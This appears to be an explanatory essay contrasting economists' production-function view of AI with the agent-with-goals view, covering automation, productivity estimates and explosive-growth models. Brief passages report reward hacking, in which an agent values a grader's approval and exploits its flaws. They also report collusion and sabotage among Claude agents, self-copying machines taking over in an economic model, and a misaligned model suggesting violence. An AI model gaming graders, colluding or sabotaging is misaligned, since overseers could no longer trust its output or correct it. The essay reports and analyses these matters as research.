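# Economists' and computer scientists' pictures of advanced AI, and how far training explains disagreement about its risks

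## Two descriptions of advanced AI: an input to production or an agent with goals

Economists usually describe artificial intelligence as something firms buy and use to make other things, much as they use machinery or electricity. In this economic picture, people own AI and markets allocate it. Decision theorists and many computer scientists use an agent picture, in which AI is a system that chooses actions to bring about goals. People who start from the economic picture tend to talk about productivity, wages and ownership, while those who start from the agent picture talk more about control, and some of them about human extinction.

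Economists and computer scientists disagree most about two possible outcomes, explosive growth and existential catastrophe. Explosive growth means the whole economy growing far faster than the historical range, with 30% a year a common threshold. At that rate an economy doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overturn.

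### One team of AI workers, described twice

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic had 1,000 copies of an early version of the language model Claude Fable 5.2 write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Martin and colleagues (2026) describe the project in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. One copy was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The company gave them 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 smaller results from an earlier proof. It told the lead to split up the work and otherwise left the team to organise itself, which it did through a shared database of tasks and notes. The job took 28.7 hours. The earlier proof had taken dozens of agents, working under a human researcher, 11 days and about three times as much model output.

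An economist would begin with a production function, a formula for how much output can be made from given amounts of inputs such as capital and labour. A bakery's production function gives the number of loaves it can make with any number of ovens and bakers. The ovens are capital, which is the produced equipment, structures and software that people own and use to make other things. The bakers' shifts are labour, which is human work. In this description the 1,000 agents are an input, most naturally a kind of capital, though economists disagree about that.

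The input has a price. The earlier proof took roughly 6 billion output tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure use), so the later one took about 2 billion. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that rate, an outside customer would pay about $80,000 for the later proof's output, or just under $3 for each hour each agent ran. The text the agents read would cost extra. The input also has an owner, who keeps whatever the agents produce, and a marginal product, which is the extra output from one more unit when everything else stays the same.

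That last condition matters a lot. When Martin and colleagues ran their agents on one shared machine, they reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half the runs of that size had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Another agent would have added little or nothing without more hardware. In Anthropic's offices, the scarce input is people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in their working sessions waiting for a human to respond.

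A cost-conscious firm adds agent-hours until the last one brings in only what it costs. If every firm does this, and every worker and investor does the equivalent, the economy can reach an equilibrium, a state in which no participant can gain by changing only their own behaviour, so prices and quantities settle. Similarly, drivers choosing between two roads reach an equilibrium when neither road is quicker.

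A decision theorist would instead describe the same 28.7 hours in terms of agents, goals and policies. An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about particular results, which are its goals. A chess program is an agent whose goal is checkmate. An agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed. For a helper on the Fermat team, the observations were the database, the files and Lean's error messages, and the actions were commands, edits and submissions.

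The standard rule for choosing well is to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. For each available action, one multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability given that action, and adds up the results:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose a helper can try a hard statement or an easy one. It has a 30% chance of succeeding at the hard one, which would be worth 10 to the project, and a 90% chance of succeeding at the easy one, which would be worth 2. If failure is worth nothing, the hard statement has an expected utility of 3 and the easy one 1.8, so the helper tries the hard one.

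The crucial question is then what the agent assigns utility to. An automatic grader checked each proof the Fermat team submitted. An agent that valued correct proofs and an agent that valued the grader's approval would have behaved identically as long as proving things was the only way to win approval. Their behavior would have diverged once one of them found a flaw in the grader. Whether or not this happened, a good record is compatible with more than one goal.

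Developers cannot determine an AI system's goal by reading its program, because they do not write the goal there. They train a network on text and then adjust it with rewards. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the rewards to an employment contract, which never covers every case, and conclude about AI systems that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". In one of their examples, a model that researchers had trained to write insecure code also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin.

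The evidence is mixed on whether today's models maximise expected utility. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models chose much as the theory requires, and other work that casts doubt on whether the models have stable preferences at all. Both the agent picture and the production function are idealisations.

### The questions each description invites

People who think of AI as an input ask how much of it there is, who owns it, what it replaces and what happens to pay. Economists at Anthropic have studied their own company in this way. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, AI agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Output per person had risen, and the junior share of technical hires had fallen, from 27% to 9% according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The change looks gentler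 outside the company so far. People interviewed at 58 firms for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) described few layoffs but reduced hiring. All 58 firms used Anthropic's model, so they are not representative of the economy.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the computing hardware produced over two years could run enough agents, using the most capable models, to work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Li and Bye stress that it is uncertain whether demand will grow fast enough to absorb this supply.

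None of these studies requires an account of the agents' goals. A production function can represent an oven that bakes unevenly as an oven with low output, but it has no obvious place for a machine with goals of its own. Economists have to think of adding those goals to the function, as a few have done.

The agent picture also has gaps. Even a complete account of a system's goals and how well it plans would not cover what the system costs to run, how many rivals it faces, how it affects wages, or whether the people who gain from it are the people who lose their jobs to it. Other agents tend to appear in this picture as obstacles or resources, but they would also be making plans and changing them.

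Anthropic has used both descriptions. In August 2026, two months before its economists published their count of agent-hours, a different team at the company published *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). The team had groups of Claude agents work together and found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. It treated the agents as peers with their own goals and behaviours, and warned that harmless quirks in individual agents might add up to outcomes nobody wanted. The economists were measuring labour demand while this team was looking for ways a system could fail, so each chose a description that suited its job.

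The word "agent" causes some confusion. Li and Bye use it to mean one continuously running session of a model, as a unit for counting work. In economic theory it can mean any decision-maker or, more narrowly, someone hired to act for someone else. Describing AI as an agent with goals is a stronger claim than Li and Bye's usage. It means that the system's behaviour is best predicted by asking what it is trying to achieve.

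### Where the two traditions came from

The agent picture is nearly as old as the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline by Muehlhauser (2012), traces it to 1951, when Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control,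 a condition later writers often omit. Good was not simply a pessimist, since his paper begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Economists paid little attention to this for decades. Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, was an exception. In late 2008 he debated it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI and its dangers, in a long series of blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

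Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another, and it plans to keep improving them in private until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. His nearest real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. Engelbart publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but within a few years he had lost most of his funding. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users. He asked why a self-improving AI should escape the same limit.

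Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed what was new. An AI that could redesign itself would be changing the thing that does the improving, whereas Engelbart's tools improved while the brains of the people improving them stayed the same. He defined intelligence as the power to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Car parts arranged at random would almost never form something that drives, so the existence of a car is evidence that a mind designed it. He remarked that Hanson was looking at populations and the use of resources, while he himself was looking at how improbable designs come about.

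Late in the exchange Yudkowsky complained that the agents in Hanson's analyses were "little black boxes", assumed to be similar to humans but cheaper and more numerous. He asked what would happen when somebody opened the boxes and began to alter the contents. Hanson replied that every workable model leaves out nearly everything, so the useful question is which omissions would mislead. He added that economists hear far more often that their agents are not human enough. The standard agents are selfish, know everything and make no mistakes, and to a first approximation nobody could tell whether they were humans or AIs. Yudkowsky partly agreed, writing that AIs resemble economic agents more than humans do, but he thought the models still left out the speed at which an AI might expand and rewrite itself. Hanson saw that as a question about how quickly a product improves, which growth economists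 had been studying for decades.

Hanson and Yudkowsky each drew on the other's field. Hanson took a scenario from computer science and examined it as if it were a business plan. Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes Good at the start and then describes the explosion as "cognitive reinvestment", treating intelligence like capital that is reinvested in a firm.

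The economics of AI became its own field only after 2017. That year the National Bureau of Economic Research, a network of mostly academic economists in the United States, held a conference on the subject whose papers became a standard reference. Later work covered adoption, jobs, wages and growth. Hadfield and Koh, writing in 2025 for a handbook on the economics of transformative AI, judged that economists had "largely focused on AI as a tool to be incorporated into production". They wanted their colleagues to study AI agents as well.

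### Habits of thought, not camps

The two pictures do not divide strictly by profession. Charles I. Jones, a leading growth economist, titled a 2024 paper *The AI Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk*. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by two other economists, Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, in which AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. Some machines copy themselves faster than they should, and buyers cannot reliably tell them from the others. In every stable equilibrium, the fast copiers take over and human consumption falls to zero. Among computer scientists, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has for years dismissed the fear that AI will wipe out humanity.

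The tools do not divide neatly between the two fields either. Expected utility is as much a part of economics as of computer science. Hadfield and Koh point out that the framework computer scientists most often use for an agent acting on incomplete information is a special case of a decision problem economists already study. Even the 2008 debate is hard to explain by training. Hanson spent nine years in AI research before he became an economist, and has long argued that competition and law would restrain powerful AIs. Yudkowsky is self-taught and has no degree.

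These two pictures raise two questions. The first is whether the pictures, carefully worked out, lead to different expectations about growth, control and catastrophe, or whether those differences come from further assumptions compatible with either picture. The second is whether professional training explains who holds which picture, and surveys and forecasting tournaments offer some evidence on this. A yes to one question does not settle the other, because the pictures could imply very different futures even if economists and computer scientists were equally likely to hold each one. The two professions could also disagree sharply about AI for reasons that have little to do with either picture, such as how fast they expect the technology to improve.

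## AI as capital: how economists model automation

Economists usually add AI to a production function by first dividing production into tasks. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, and Pascual Restrepo developed this approach to explain automation in general, with industrial robots as a leading case. Economists have since applied it to AI with few changes.

### Tasks, and who does them

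*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) models all output as coming from tasks, each done by either labour or capital. An insurance company, for example, has to read claims, check documents, estimate damage, telephone customers and pay them. If a machine can do a task, the company compares the hourly wage divided by what a worker gets done in an hour with the hourly cost of the machine divided by what it gets done in an hour, and picks the cheaper. For many tasks the company has no choice, because no machine can do them. Automation means that a machine becomes able to do a task that only people could do before.

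Suppose an economy spends its income equally on 100 tasks and people do 60 of them, so workers receive 60% of income. Machines then take over five of the workers' tasks at 30% lower cost. Saving 30% on 5% of all spending raises output by roughly 1.5%, which is the productivity effect. But workers now receive 55% of 101.5 instead of 60% of 100. If the same number of people want work, their average pay falls by about 7%. The displacement effect causes this loss, and output would have to rise by 9% to make up for it. If the machines had been 2% cheaper than the workers instead of 30%, the displacement would have been just as large, but output would have risen by only 0.1%.

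New tasks have the opposite effect. If five new tasks for people replaced five that machines do, workers' share would return to 60% and workers would be better off than at the start. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. They estimate that American employment grew more slowly in the three decades before their paper because displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement and productivity growth had weakened.

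The economist Tyler Cowen objected to this emphasis in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026). He said that automation has made people rich since the Industrial Revolution, and that labour's share of American income has fallen only from 62% to 60% if pay in stock is counted. Acemoglu answered that automation came together with new tasks, which now account for 40% to 50% of the work Americans do. When he and Restrepo looked at industrial robots separately, they found that wages fell among the workers whose jobs the robots took. Both could be right, since Cowen was describing the combined effect of automation and new tasks, and Acemoglu the effect of automation alone.

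### When one input becomes nearly free

How much an economy gains from cheap machines depends on how easily machine work can replace other inputs. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If machine work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, firms use about σ% more of it relative to human work. The constant-elasticity production function assumes that σ stays the same whatever amounts of the two inputs firms use:

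Y = [a·M^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, M is machine work, L is human work, and a is the weight on machines. When σ is exactly 1, the formula divides by zero, so economists use its limit, Y = M^a·L^(1 − a).

Suppose a is 0.5 and the economy starts with one unit of each input, which together make one unit of output. Machine work then becomes so cheap that the economy uses 100 times as much of it, and later 10,000 times as much, while the number of workers stays the same.

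| Machine work | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 100 | 1.9998 |

With σ = 2, the middle row comes from (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1)² = 30.25. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5) = 1.98. In that last column, output stays below 2 however much machine work is added. Similarly, a bakery with the same few bakers can make only so much bread, even if extra ovens are free.

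If each input earns its marginal product, the hundredfold increase also changes labour's share of income, which falls from 50% to 9% when σ is 2 and rises to 99% when σ is 0.5. Wages rise several times over in both cases. They can never fall in this formula when machine work increases, because more of one input never makes the other less productive. The task model allows wages to fall, because automation there changes which jobs are open to people as well as how many machines they work with.

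The elasticity can also describe how easily one task substitutes for another. Even if AI took over all the document checking, the insurer would still need somebody to inspect the damaged house. If σ between tasks is 0.5, unlimited free machine work on half the tasks (by weight) at most doubles output. The limit is a tenfold increase if machines do 90% of the tasks, and a hundredfold increase if they do 99%. Some economists call the remaining tasks weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which weak links hold growth back even when AI also automates research. It also cites a rival model by Davidson and colleagues in which fast enough automation overcomes them.

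### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025) estimated AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantity of capital and labour does not explain. His paper, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in April 2024.

His method rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When some activity becomes slightly cheaper, the gain for the whole economy is the activity's share of the economy multiplied by the proportional saving:

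TFP gain ≈ share of the economy × cost saving

If a country spends 3% of its GDP on electricity and electricity becomes 10% cheaper to make, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 0.3%. Firms will also rearrange production to use more electricity, but this adds almost nothing if the cost reduction is small, because they had already arranged production so that small changes brought no gain. This result, known as Hulten's theorem, requires small changes and prices that reflect what things are worth.

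*AI Economics* (2026), a blog post about this and a later estimate, sets out the calculation as a product of four numbers. Acemoglu's values were:

- 19.9% of tasks, by economic weight, are ones that AI could affect, according to ratings of what language models and related software could speed up.
- Firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, a figure he took from a study of computer vision.
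- AI saves 27% of labour costs in those tasks. This is the average of a 40% saving in an experiment on professional writing and a 14% gain in a study of customer support.
- Labour makes up about 53.5% of the cost of the tasks.

The first two numbers give 4.6% of tasks, and the last two give an average cost saving of 14.4%. Multiplying these percentages gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the experiments had tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks lowered the estimate to 0.53%. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives the corresponding estimates in the first draft as 0.71% and 0.55%.

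Other inputs give quite different answers:

| Share of all tasks | Saving in labour costs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 27% | 0.66% |
| 4.6% | 100% | 2.5% |
| 19.9% | 27% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 27% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 80% | 21% |

The result depends mainly on the share of tasks. Even if AI did all the human work in Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks at no cost, TFP would rise by only 2.5% in a decade. If the share were half of all tasks, his modest cost saving would bring a gain about eleven times his estimate. The last rows are rough because the theorem is about small changes. A 21% fall in costs would let the same inputs produce about 27% more, but a shortage of computers, or of other work for displaced workers, would lower the figure.

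The largest of these gains averages about 2% a year and ends when the automation does, so none of them is explosive growth. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu's paper dismisses the channels that could matter most, such as AI speeding up research. The formula covers the cost of doing today's tasks, so it is a poor guide to how fast AI might help people discover new technologies.

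### How the inputs look in late 2026

The 27% saving now looks low. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimates averaged about 90 minutes, and AI cut that time by about 80%. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth*, the company extrapolated from this to TFP growth of 1.1% a year, which is about 17 times Acemoglu's annual rate.

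There are reasons to discount Anthropic's figure. People bring Claude the tasks it is good at, and Claude itself supplied the time estimates. Anthropic also initially counted failed tasks as successes. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that among requests sent by software, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person under an hour and 45% of those that would take more than five hours. Even halved, Anthropic's original figure is more than eight times Acemoglu's.

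*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which ran experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, put an average productivity gain of 175% into Acemoglu's formula and got productivity growth of about 20% over a decade. But the formula uses cost savings, which can't exceed 100%, and a worker who becomes 175% more productive costs 64% less per unit of work. With Acemoglu's other inputs, a 64% saving gives growth of about 1.6%. Even the 175% figure gives only about 4% on his 4.6% of tasks, so reaching 20% also requires applying it to close to the full 19.9% of tasks.

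The share of tasks is harder to update because it depends on firms as well as on models. The exposure ratings date from 2023, before AI agents could work for hours on their own. But Acemoglu still put the share at about 5% in a June 2026 interview, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg 2026). A month later he told Cowen that he would raise his estimates "a little bit, but not radically". He said that models had improved faster than he expected, but that the applications that would let ordinary businesses use them had developed sluggishly. In October, according to a revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity*, he acknowledged that AI agents had also arrived sooner than he expected, and repeated that adoption was slow.

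He has some evidence for the slowness. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites Danish administrative records in which adopting chatbots had little effect on earnings or hours. It also points out that forecasts like Acemoglu's depend on how the gains vary across tasks and firms, which economists rarely measure directly. But the Danish evidence is about chatbots rather than agents, and it may miss some time savings because a worker who finishes early may not report fewer hours.

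Cowen suggested that AI would add at least half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, much as computers did in the late 1990s. The formula gives roughly that, 6.4% over ten years, if AI saves 60% of labour costs in all of the 19.9% of tasks. In late 2026, 6.4% seems at least as plausible as 0.66%, though it assumes that firms adopt AI much faster than Acemoglu expects. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that much larger gains from automation would require AI that comes close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. He doubts that AGI is near.

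### What the models leave out

This calculation cannot produce a catastrophe, whatever the inputs. If AI did every task for free, the formula would give a very large gain in productivity. The assumptions that rule out a catastrophe are so common that economists seldom discuss them in papers.

Capital has an owner, who decides how to use it and receives what it earns. The income from automation therefore still goes to people, even if some people lose from it.

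Capital also has no aims. A machine in the task model has only a cost and an hourly output for each task. Firms choose which tasks to give it and households choose what to buy, so only firms and households have preferences over outcomes in the sense used in expected utility theory.

Finally, the models assume that property rights hold. Property changes hands only when both sides agree to a sale, so a machine's owner can undercut workers, but nobody can rob them. The simplest versions also take the number of people as given, which rules out extinction by assumption.

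AI can do plenty of harm under these assumptions. Workers can lose their livelihoods, and Acemoglu's 2024 paper discusses new tasks that earn money but make society worse off, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) describes a model of "agentic AI" in which people who can rely on good AI put less effort into learning, and so add less to the knowledge everyone shares. Better AI can make a collapse of that knowledge more likely. The damage in this model comes from people's decisions about how much to learn and doesn't require the AI to have goals of its own, despite the word "agentic".

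Economists can leave AI's aims out of a model without denying that AI could have any. An engineer calculating the load on a footbridge treats pedestrians as weight, while knowing they are more than that. This simplification works for predicting whether the bridge will stand, but is useless for predicting whether the crowd will panic.

Acemoglu has left out AI's aims, but he does not deny that AI can behave in ways nobody wanted. In an essay whose abstract appears in the Living Library's *Harms of AI*, he argued that AI's harms come from how companies and governments use it and are not inherent in the technology. In a column that MIT News quotes, he wrote that the risk is not "only (or even mainly)" that superintelligent machines will rule over people. But by autumn 2026, in an article that Gans (2026) discusses in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he was calling it obvious that current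 models do things that conflict with human objectives. He calls the problem "distorted intelligence": developers train models on measures of success that they cannot fully specify, and the models meet those measures in ways nobody authorised. According to Gans, he wants to confine AI to safe domains and treat it more like a man-made pathogen than an everyday tool.

The economist Joshua Gans comes closer to a denial, arguing that AI has no mind of its own because with machine learning "there is always a human choosing the objective function", the formula that training tries to maximise. A human does choose that formula, but as Hadfield and Koh pointed out, the choice does not determine what the trained system will pursue. Gans accepts that an AI could be both superintelligent and distorted. He would rather deal with failures as they appear, as societies do with people, because strict limits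 in advance would stop most of the experiments through which people learn what AI is good for.

An estimate like 0.66% therefore bears on catastrophe only indirectly. Someone who thinks AI will do little useful work in the next ten years has some reason to doubt that it could overpower anyone in that time. But that reason rests on a judgement about what AI will be able to do, which is an assumption in Acemoglu's formula rather than a result of it. His 4.6% is also only a rough guide to AI's abilities, because it counts the tasks that firms would find it profitable to automate, and AI may be capable of many things that no firm would pay for.

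## Explosive growth: what the models allow and why most economists doubt it

An ordinary textbook growth model will produce explosive growth, of 30% a year or more, if machines can replace workers cheaply enough. Most economists doubt that this will happen, because the result depends on conditions about cost, speed and spending that they think real economies will not meet.

### Growth when machines replace workers

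An economy can turn its output into more machines, but not into more workers. If machines multiply while the workforce stays the same size, each new machine adds less output than the last. Eventually investment does little more than replace worn-out machines, and output per person grows only as fast as technology improves. Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that American growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years.

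This limit disappears if machines can do everything that workers do. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show that output is then proportional to the stock of machines:

Y = A·K

K is the value of the machines, and A is the output that a dollar's worth of machines makes in a year. If society reinvests a share s of its output, and a share δ of the machines wears out each year, then machines and output both grow at the rate

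growth = s·A − δ

Suppose society reinvests 20% of output, 5% of machines wear out each year, and each dollar's worth of machines produces $1.75 of output a year. Growth is then 0.20 × 1.75 − 0.05, or 30% a year. An economy that starts at 100 reaches 130 after one year, 371 after five and 1,379 after ten, with no new technology. If A, the output per dollar of machines, also rises by 2% a year, growth is about 33% in the first year and about 40% ten years later.

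Even with full automation, whether growth explodes depends on how much work a dollar's worth of AI can do. The United States produces about $29 trillion a year with about $70 trillion of capital, or roughly 40 cents of output per dollar of capital. At that value of A, growth would be only 3%.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, estimated how much society would have to save for AI to push growth above 30% a year. They assumed that matching a human brain takes about 10^15 computing operations per second. At 2023 prices, the hardware and power for one artificial worker would then cost about $15,000. In their model, growth exceeds 30% at that price if society saves about 20% of its output, as Western countries often have. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, society would have to save all of its output. But hardware prices were halving about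 every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years. The estimate leaves out the cost of robots, which could be large.

### Growth when output speeds up research

If machines also do research, extra output pays for more research, which improves technology and raises output again. In a simple version of this feedback, the growth rate of technology depends on how advanced technology already is:

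growth rate of A = c·A^φ

If φ is zero, technology grows at the constant rate c. If φ is negative, growth slows as technology advances. If φ is positive, growth speeds up so much that A, starting at 1, would become infinite after 1/(c·φ) years. Economists call this hyperbolic growth. The table shows a path with c = 2% and φ = 1, for which A = 1/(1 − 0.02t) after t years.

| Year | Technology | Growth rate | Technology at a steady 2% |
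|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 25 | 2 | 4% | 1.6 |
| 37.5 | 4 | 8% | 2.1 |
| 43.75 | 8 | 16% | 2.4 |
| 46.9 | 16 | 32% | 2.5 |

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. No real economy could double infinitely many times, so something outside the formula would stop the acceleration. Growth would still be only 4% a year halfway to the date of the explosion, but it could pass 30% well before the acceleration stopped.

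In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) work out when φ would be positive. They use λ for how strongly progress responds to extra research effort, and β for how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If machines do the research but production still needs people, the supply of machines grows only in line with technology, and φ equals λ − β. In the best-known estimate, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, λ is about a third of β. That makes φ negative, so automating research would bring a burst of growth but no lasting explosion.

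The burst could be large. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with software as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million artificial researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The total computing power of Nvidia chips had been doubling about every ten months.

If machines do all the production as well, their number can grow without better technology. Growth in this model is then hyperbolic, no matter how hard ideas become to find. Partial automation can also produce hyperbolic growth if the elasticity of substitution between machine and human work, σ, is 1. With Bloom's estimate, machines would then have to do all the research and about two thirds of production.

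Yudkowsky tried to express the same feedback in economic terms, starting from the agent picture. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* asks what return an AI would get from using its intelligence to improve itself. Its ability would explode if each improvement made a bigger one possible, and level off if each made only a smaller one possible. This is the question about φ, applied to a mind instead of an economy. Yudkowsky had no measured curve of returns and argued from cases such as human evolution, in which he thought fairly modest changes to the brain had brought very large gains in ability. He asked all sides to state which curves they thought history had ruled out.

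One of Aghion and colleagues' examples is a self-improving AI of this kind, whose cognitive ability becomes infinite in finite time. But output also depends on physical work. If that work is essential, the intelligence explosion causes explosive growth only if the AI can also make physical work vastly more productive.

### Even odds by 2100

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth and judged each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. Even so, they put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even, assuming AI that can do most or all human work arrives this century. They thought any estimate under 20% was unreasonably low.

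The odds of explosive growth are lower than the separate ratings might suggest because a single successful objection is enough to rule it out. Suppose five of the objections each had a 15% chance of being right and four each had a 5% chance. If they were independent, there would be only a 36% chance that all nine were wrong. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the objections to be correlated, which raises that chance. For example, if intelligence turns out to be extremely powerful, AI will probably find ways around several bottlenecks at once.

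Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds are a judgement, not a result of their equations. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) called their paper useful as a thought experiment but methodologically limited. Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar point, since they apply growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

### The main objections

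The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast-growing productivity tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Farming became so productive that rich countries now spend little on it, so further improvements hardly affect total growth. Spending moves to services such as nursing, which are harder to speed up. This effect, called Baumol's cost disease, could prevent explosive growth if some essential tasks are hard to automate. Jones notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive.

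Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the gains could be enormous even with bottlenecks. If machines take over 90% of tasks, the people who did them can move to the remaining 10%, putting ten times as many workers on each. With σ at 0.5 and unlimited machine work, output rises a hundredfold, compared with tenfold if nobody moves. Growth would average more than 30% a year if the hundredfold rise came within 17 years, but less than 10% if it took 50. The same arithmetic applies to work that people prefer humans to do, such as playing in chess tournaments. The calculation is generous because it relies on displaced accountants being able to become nurses and on machine work being practically unlimited.

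Slow adoption could also turn an explosion into merely fast growth. Korinek told Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that AI will have no economic impact if it "can do amazing things but nobody uses it." If output grows 10,000-fold over 35 years, it grows about 30% a year, but over 80 years the rate is only about 12%. Erdil and Besiroglu thought 30 to 40 years was about the slowest plausible transition. They also said that steady automation would produce most of its growth near the end, when machines took over the last tasks holding up all the others. Delays are therefore a strong reason to doubt an explosion by 2035 but a much weaker reason to doubt one by 2100.

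Ideas may also keep getting harder to find. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing, where AI might be a better fisherman but "it would not change what is in the pond". Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why AI research might still have better returns than human research has had. One is that developers can copy their best model, whereas a growing research profession has to hire less able people. Allowing for this raises the estimate of λ/β from a third to about three fifths, which is still too low for research alone to cause an explosion. In semiconductors the ratio might be about 5, if progress there did not depend on discoveries made elsewhere. But research may need data from real economic activity, which more computing cannot replace.

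Factories, chips and power stations take time to build. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year, with peaks near 15%, so an explosion would require about twice the fastest pace on record. Natural resources seem less of an obstacle for now. They receive less than 5% of income, and people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers to the Earth. Trammell and Korinek show that if resources always received 5% of income and machines did everything else, output would grow 20 times as fast as technology, so technological progress of 1% a year would bring growth of 20%. When capital's share is a third, the same progress brings growth of about 1.5%.

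Governments might stop or slow the process. Leading AI systems need huge computing centres, which are easier to monitor than laptops. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that restrictions would last for decades, because the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling and countries have strong reasons to defect. From the 1780s, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smuggling made the bans largely ineffective, and England had dropped them by the 1840s. The comparison is loose, because England wanted to keep the technology to itself rather than avoid using it. A rule that only humans may act as judges seems easier to enforce, and it would limit growth as any other bottleneck would.

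Finally, official statistics might miss explosive growth. GDP measures what people pay for, so free services such as Wikipedia barely count. But by one estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, including free content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014. Measurement errors would have to become hundreds of times larger to hide growth of 30%.

### Looking for signs in the data

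Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for evidence that such an acceleration was near. Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize, treated the ease with which information technology can replace other inputs as the key question. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists six signs from the version he published in 2021:

- Capital can replace labour easily, with σ above 1.
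- Productivity growth is rising.
- Capital's share of income is rising.
- Capital is growing faster than output.
- Computers and software make up a growing share of capital.
- A growing amount of productivity growth is missing from official accounts.

Nordhaus concluded in both versions that the singularity was not near. Trammell and Korinek say that extending his analysis to 2025 does not change that conclusion.

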